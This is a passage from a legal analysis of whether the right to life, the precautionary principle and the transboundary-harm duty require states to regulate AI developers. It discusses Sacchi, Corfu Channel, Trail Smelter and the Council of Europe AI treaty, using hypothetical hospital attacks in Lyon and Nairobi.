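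The answer probably depends on how much the model contributed. If it found the flaw in the hospital's software, wrote the code and ran the attack from a server in California, the link would be fairly direct. If it only explained to the attackers how hospital networks are usually organised, which they could have read in a textbook, the link would be weak.

Foreseeability would be easier to establish if tests had shown that the model could break into such networks. Argentina did not need to foresee which child would catch malaria, so the United States would presumably not need to foresee an attack on Lyon specifically. But emissions were certain to add to global warming, whereas a model with dangerous abilities may never cause a death. A court would have to decide how likely misuse must be before a state has to act, and *Sacchi* gives no guidance on that.

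If the families succeeded on all these points, they would establish only that the patients were within American jurisdiction. They would still have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable measures, and they would normally have to try the American courts first. In reality they could not bring the complaint, because the United States rejects both the test and the complaints procedure.

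The same complaint could go further against France, which was one of the states in the *Sacchi* cases and has accepted complaints procedures under both the Covenant and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. If a model built in Paris contributed to deaths in Nairobi, the families could complain to a UN committee whose test is more favourable to them than the Strasbourg court's. They would have to choose carefully where to complain first, because France does not allow the Human Rights Committee to consider a case that another international body has already examined. If they won, France should take the committee's finding seriously, but it would not be a binding judgment. The United Kingdom has accepted neither procedure.

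### Does the right to life already require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is, but argue that the possible loss is so large that states must act anyway.

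They first argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, citing environmental treaties and a 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. The chamber told states that sponsor deep-sea mining to take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Their next claim is that human rights bodies have brought precaution into the right to life. They conclude that states must assess the risks of AI from both public and private developers, and must have laws to control those risks, covering matters such as licensing and supervision.

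They also answer the objection that regulation would give up definite benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precautions against a possible catastrophe when nobody can calculate its probability. This reasonably answers a government that wants to wait for proof, but it supports precaution more as good policy than as an existing legal duty.

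The conclusion goes further than the legal authorities support. General Comment 36 endorses precaution in a paragraph about the environment, as the Inter-American Court did in its 2017 opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia by people from the Torres Strait Islands, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Öneryıldız* as a case about a danger that had not yet materialised. But experts had warned the Turkish authorities about the methane two years before it exploded, so the danger was known, unlike one whose existence scientists dispute.

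They concede that states and courts have not settled whether precaution obliges a state to regulate or merely justifies regulation the state has chosen. They would like developers to have to prove that a model is safe before selling it, but acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. They also leave the specific form of regulation to later research, which makes it hard to say when a state would be in breach.

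Druzin and colleagues devote one paragraph to people outside the regulating state. They cite the Inter-American opinion of 2017 and say that its principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life that originates on a state's territory, including AI. This is not at all clear, because the opinion concerned environmental damage, the United States and China are not parties to the treaty it interprets, and the Strasbourg Court had refused to adopt this approach the year before the article appeared.

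This gap matters less when a danger threatens everyone. An AI disaster that could wipe out humanity would kill people in California, and the United States has a duty to protect their right to life even on its own narrow reading of the Covenant. If Druzin and colleagues are right about precaution, that duty would be enough to require regulation. Their argument is much less help to the patients in Lyon, because a hospital attack in France may not endanger anyone in the United States.

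### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Under international law, states also owe one another a duty that applies whether or not a victim is within any state's human rights jurisdiction. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and declared in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used so that fumes cause serious injury in another.

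In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice stated a broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The judges did not determine who had laid the mines, but they concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. If American officials knew that criminals were using a Californian server to attack French hospitals, France could cite this case to argue that the officials should at least have warned France.

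The modern duty requires a state to use its available means to prevent significant harm. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The duty is one of diligence, so harm alone does not prove a breach. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty is part of customary law, which binds the United States and China. It also confirmed that a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies.

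These authorities mostly concern the environment, and it is uncertain whether the duty covers harm caused through a computer network. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, limited its articles on preventing cross-border harm to activities that cause it through their "physical consequences". Fumes and polluted water clearly qualify. If a command sent from a server in California to a hospital computer in Lyon killed patients, the case would be harder to classify, because the deaths would be physical but nothing like smoke or water would have crossed the border.

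*Corfu Channel* may fit better because its rule is not limited to pollution, but states disagree about how it applies online. France has said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The United States and the United Kingdom have doubted that this is a binding rule, and an argument based on custom is hard to win against a state that disputes the custom.

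Only France, not the families, could make the claim. France could protest, negotiate or demand compensation, but it could not force the United States or China to appear before the International Court of Justice, because neither accepts the court's jurisdiction in general. If France were sure of its legal position, it could respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a duty it owed the United States, though it might hesitate if it were worried about tariffs.

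### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe has also written a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join it. Parties must manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and consider whether some uses require a ban or moratorium.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so in late October, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of more than three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe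 Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It is not known to have entered into force by early December 2026.

France has not signed the treaty in its own name, but once the treaty is in force, the EU's ratification will bind France in the areas that EU law covers. The United States' signature does not oblige it to regulate developers.

Each party must address the risks that private companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them directly or take other suitable measures. Norway chose to apply the principles directly. The EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act, for companies that supply or use AI systems in the Union. That declaration would not cover a Paris company that sold a drug-dosing model only to hospitals in Kenya.

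The treaty also does not create a court. A family in Lyon or Nairobi could not bring a complaint under it, even against a state that had ratified it, and would have to rely on national courts or another human rights treaty.
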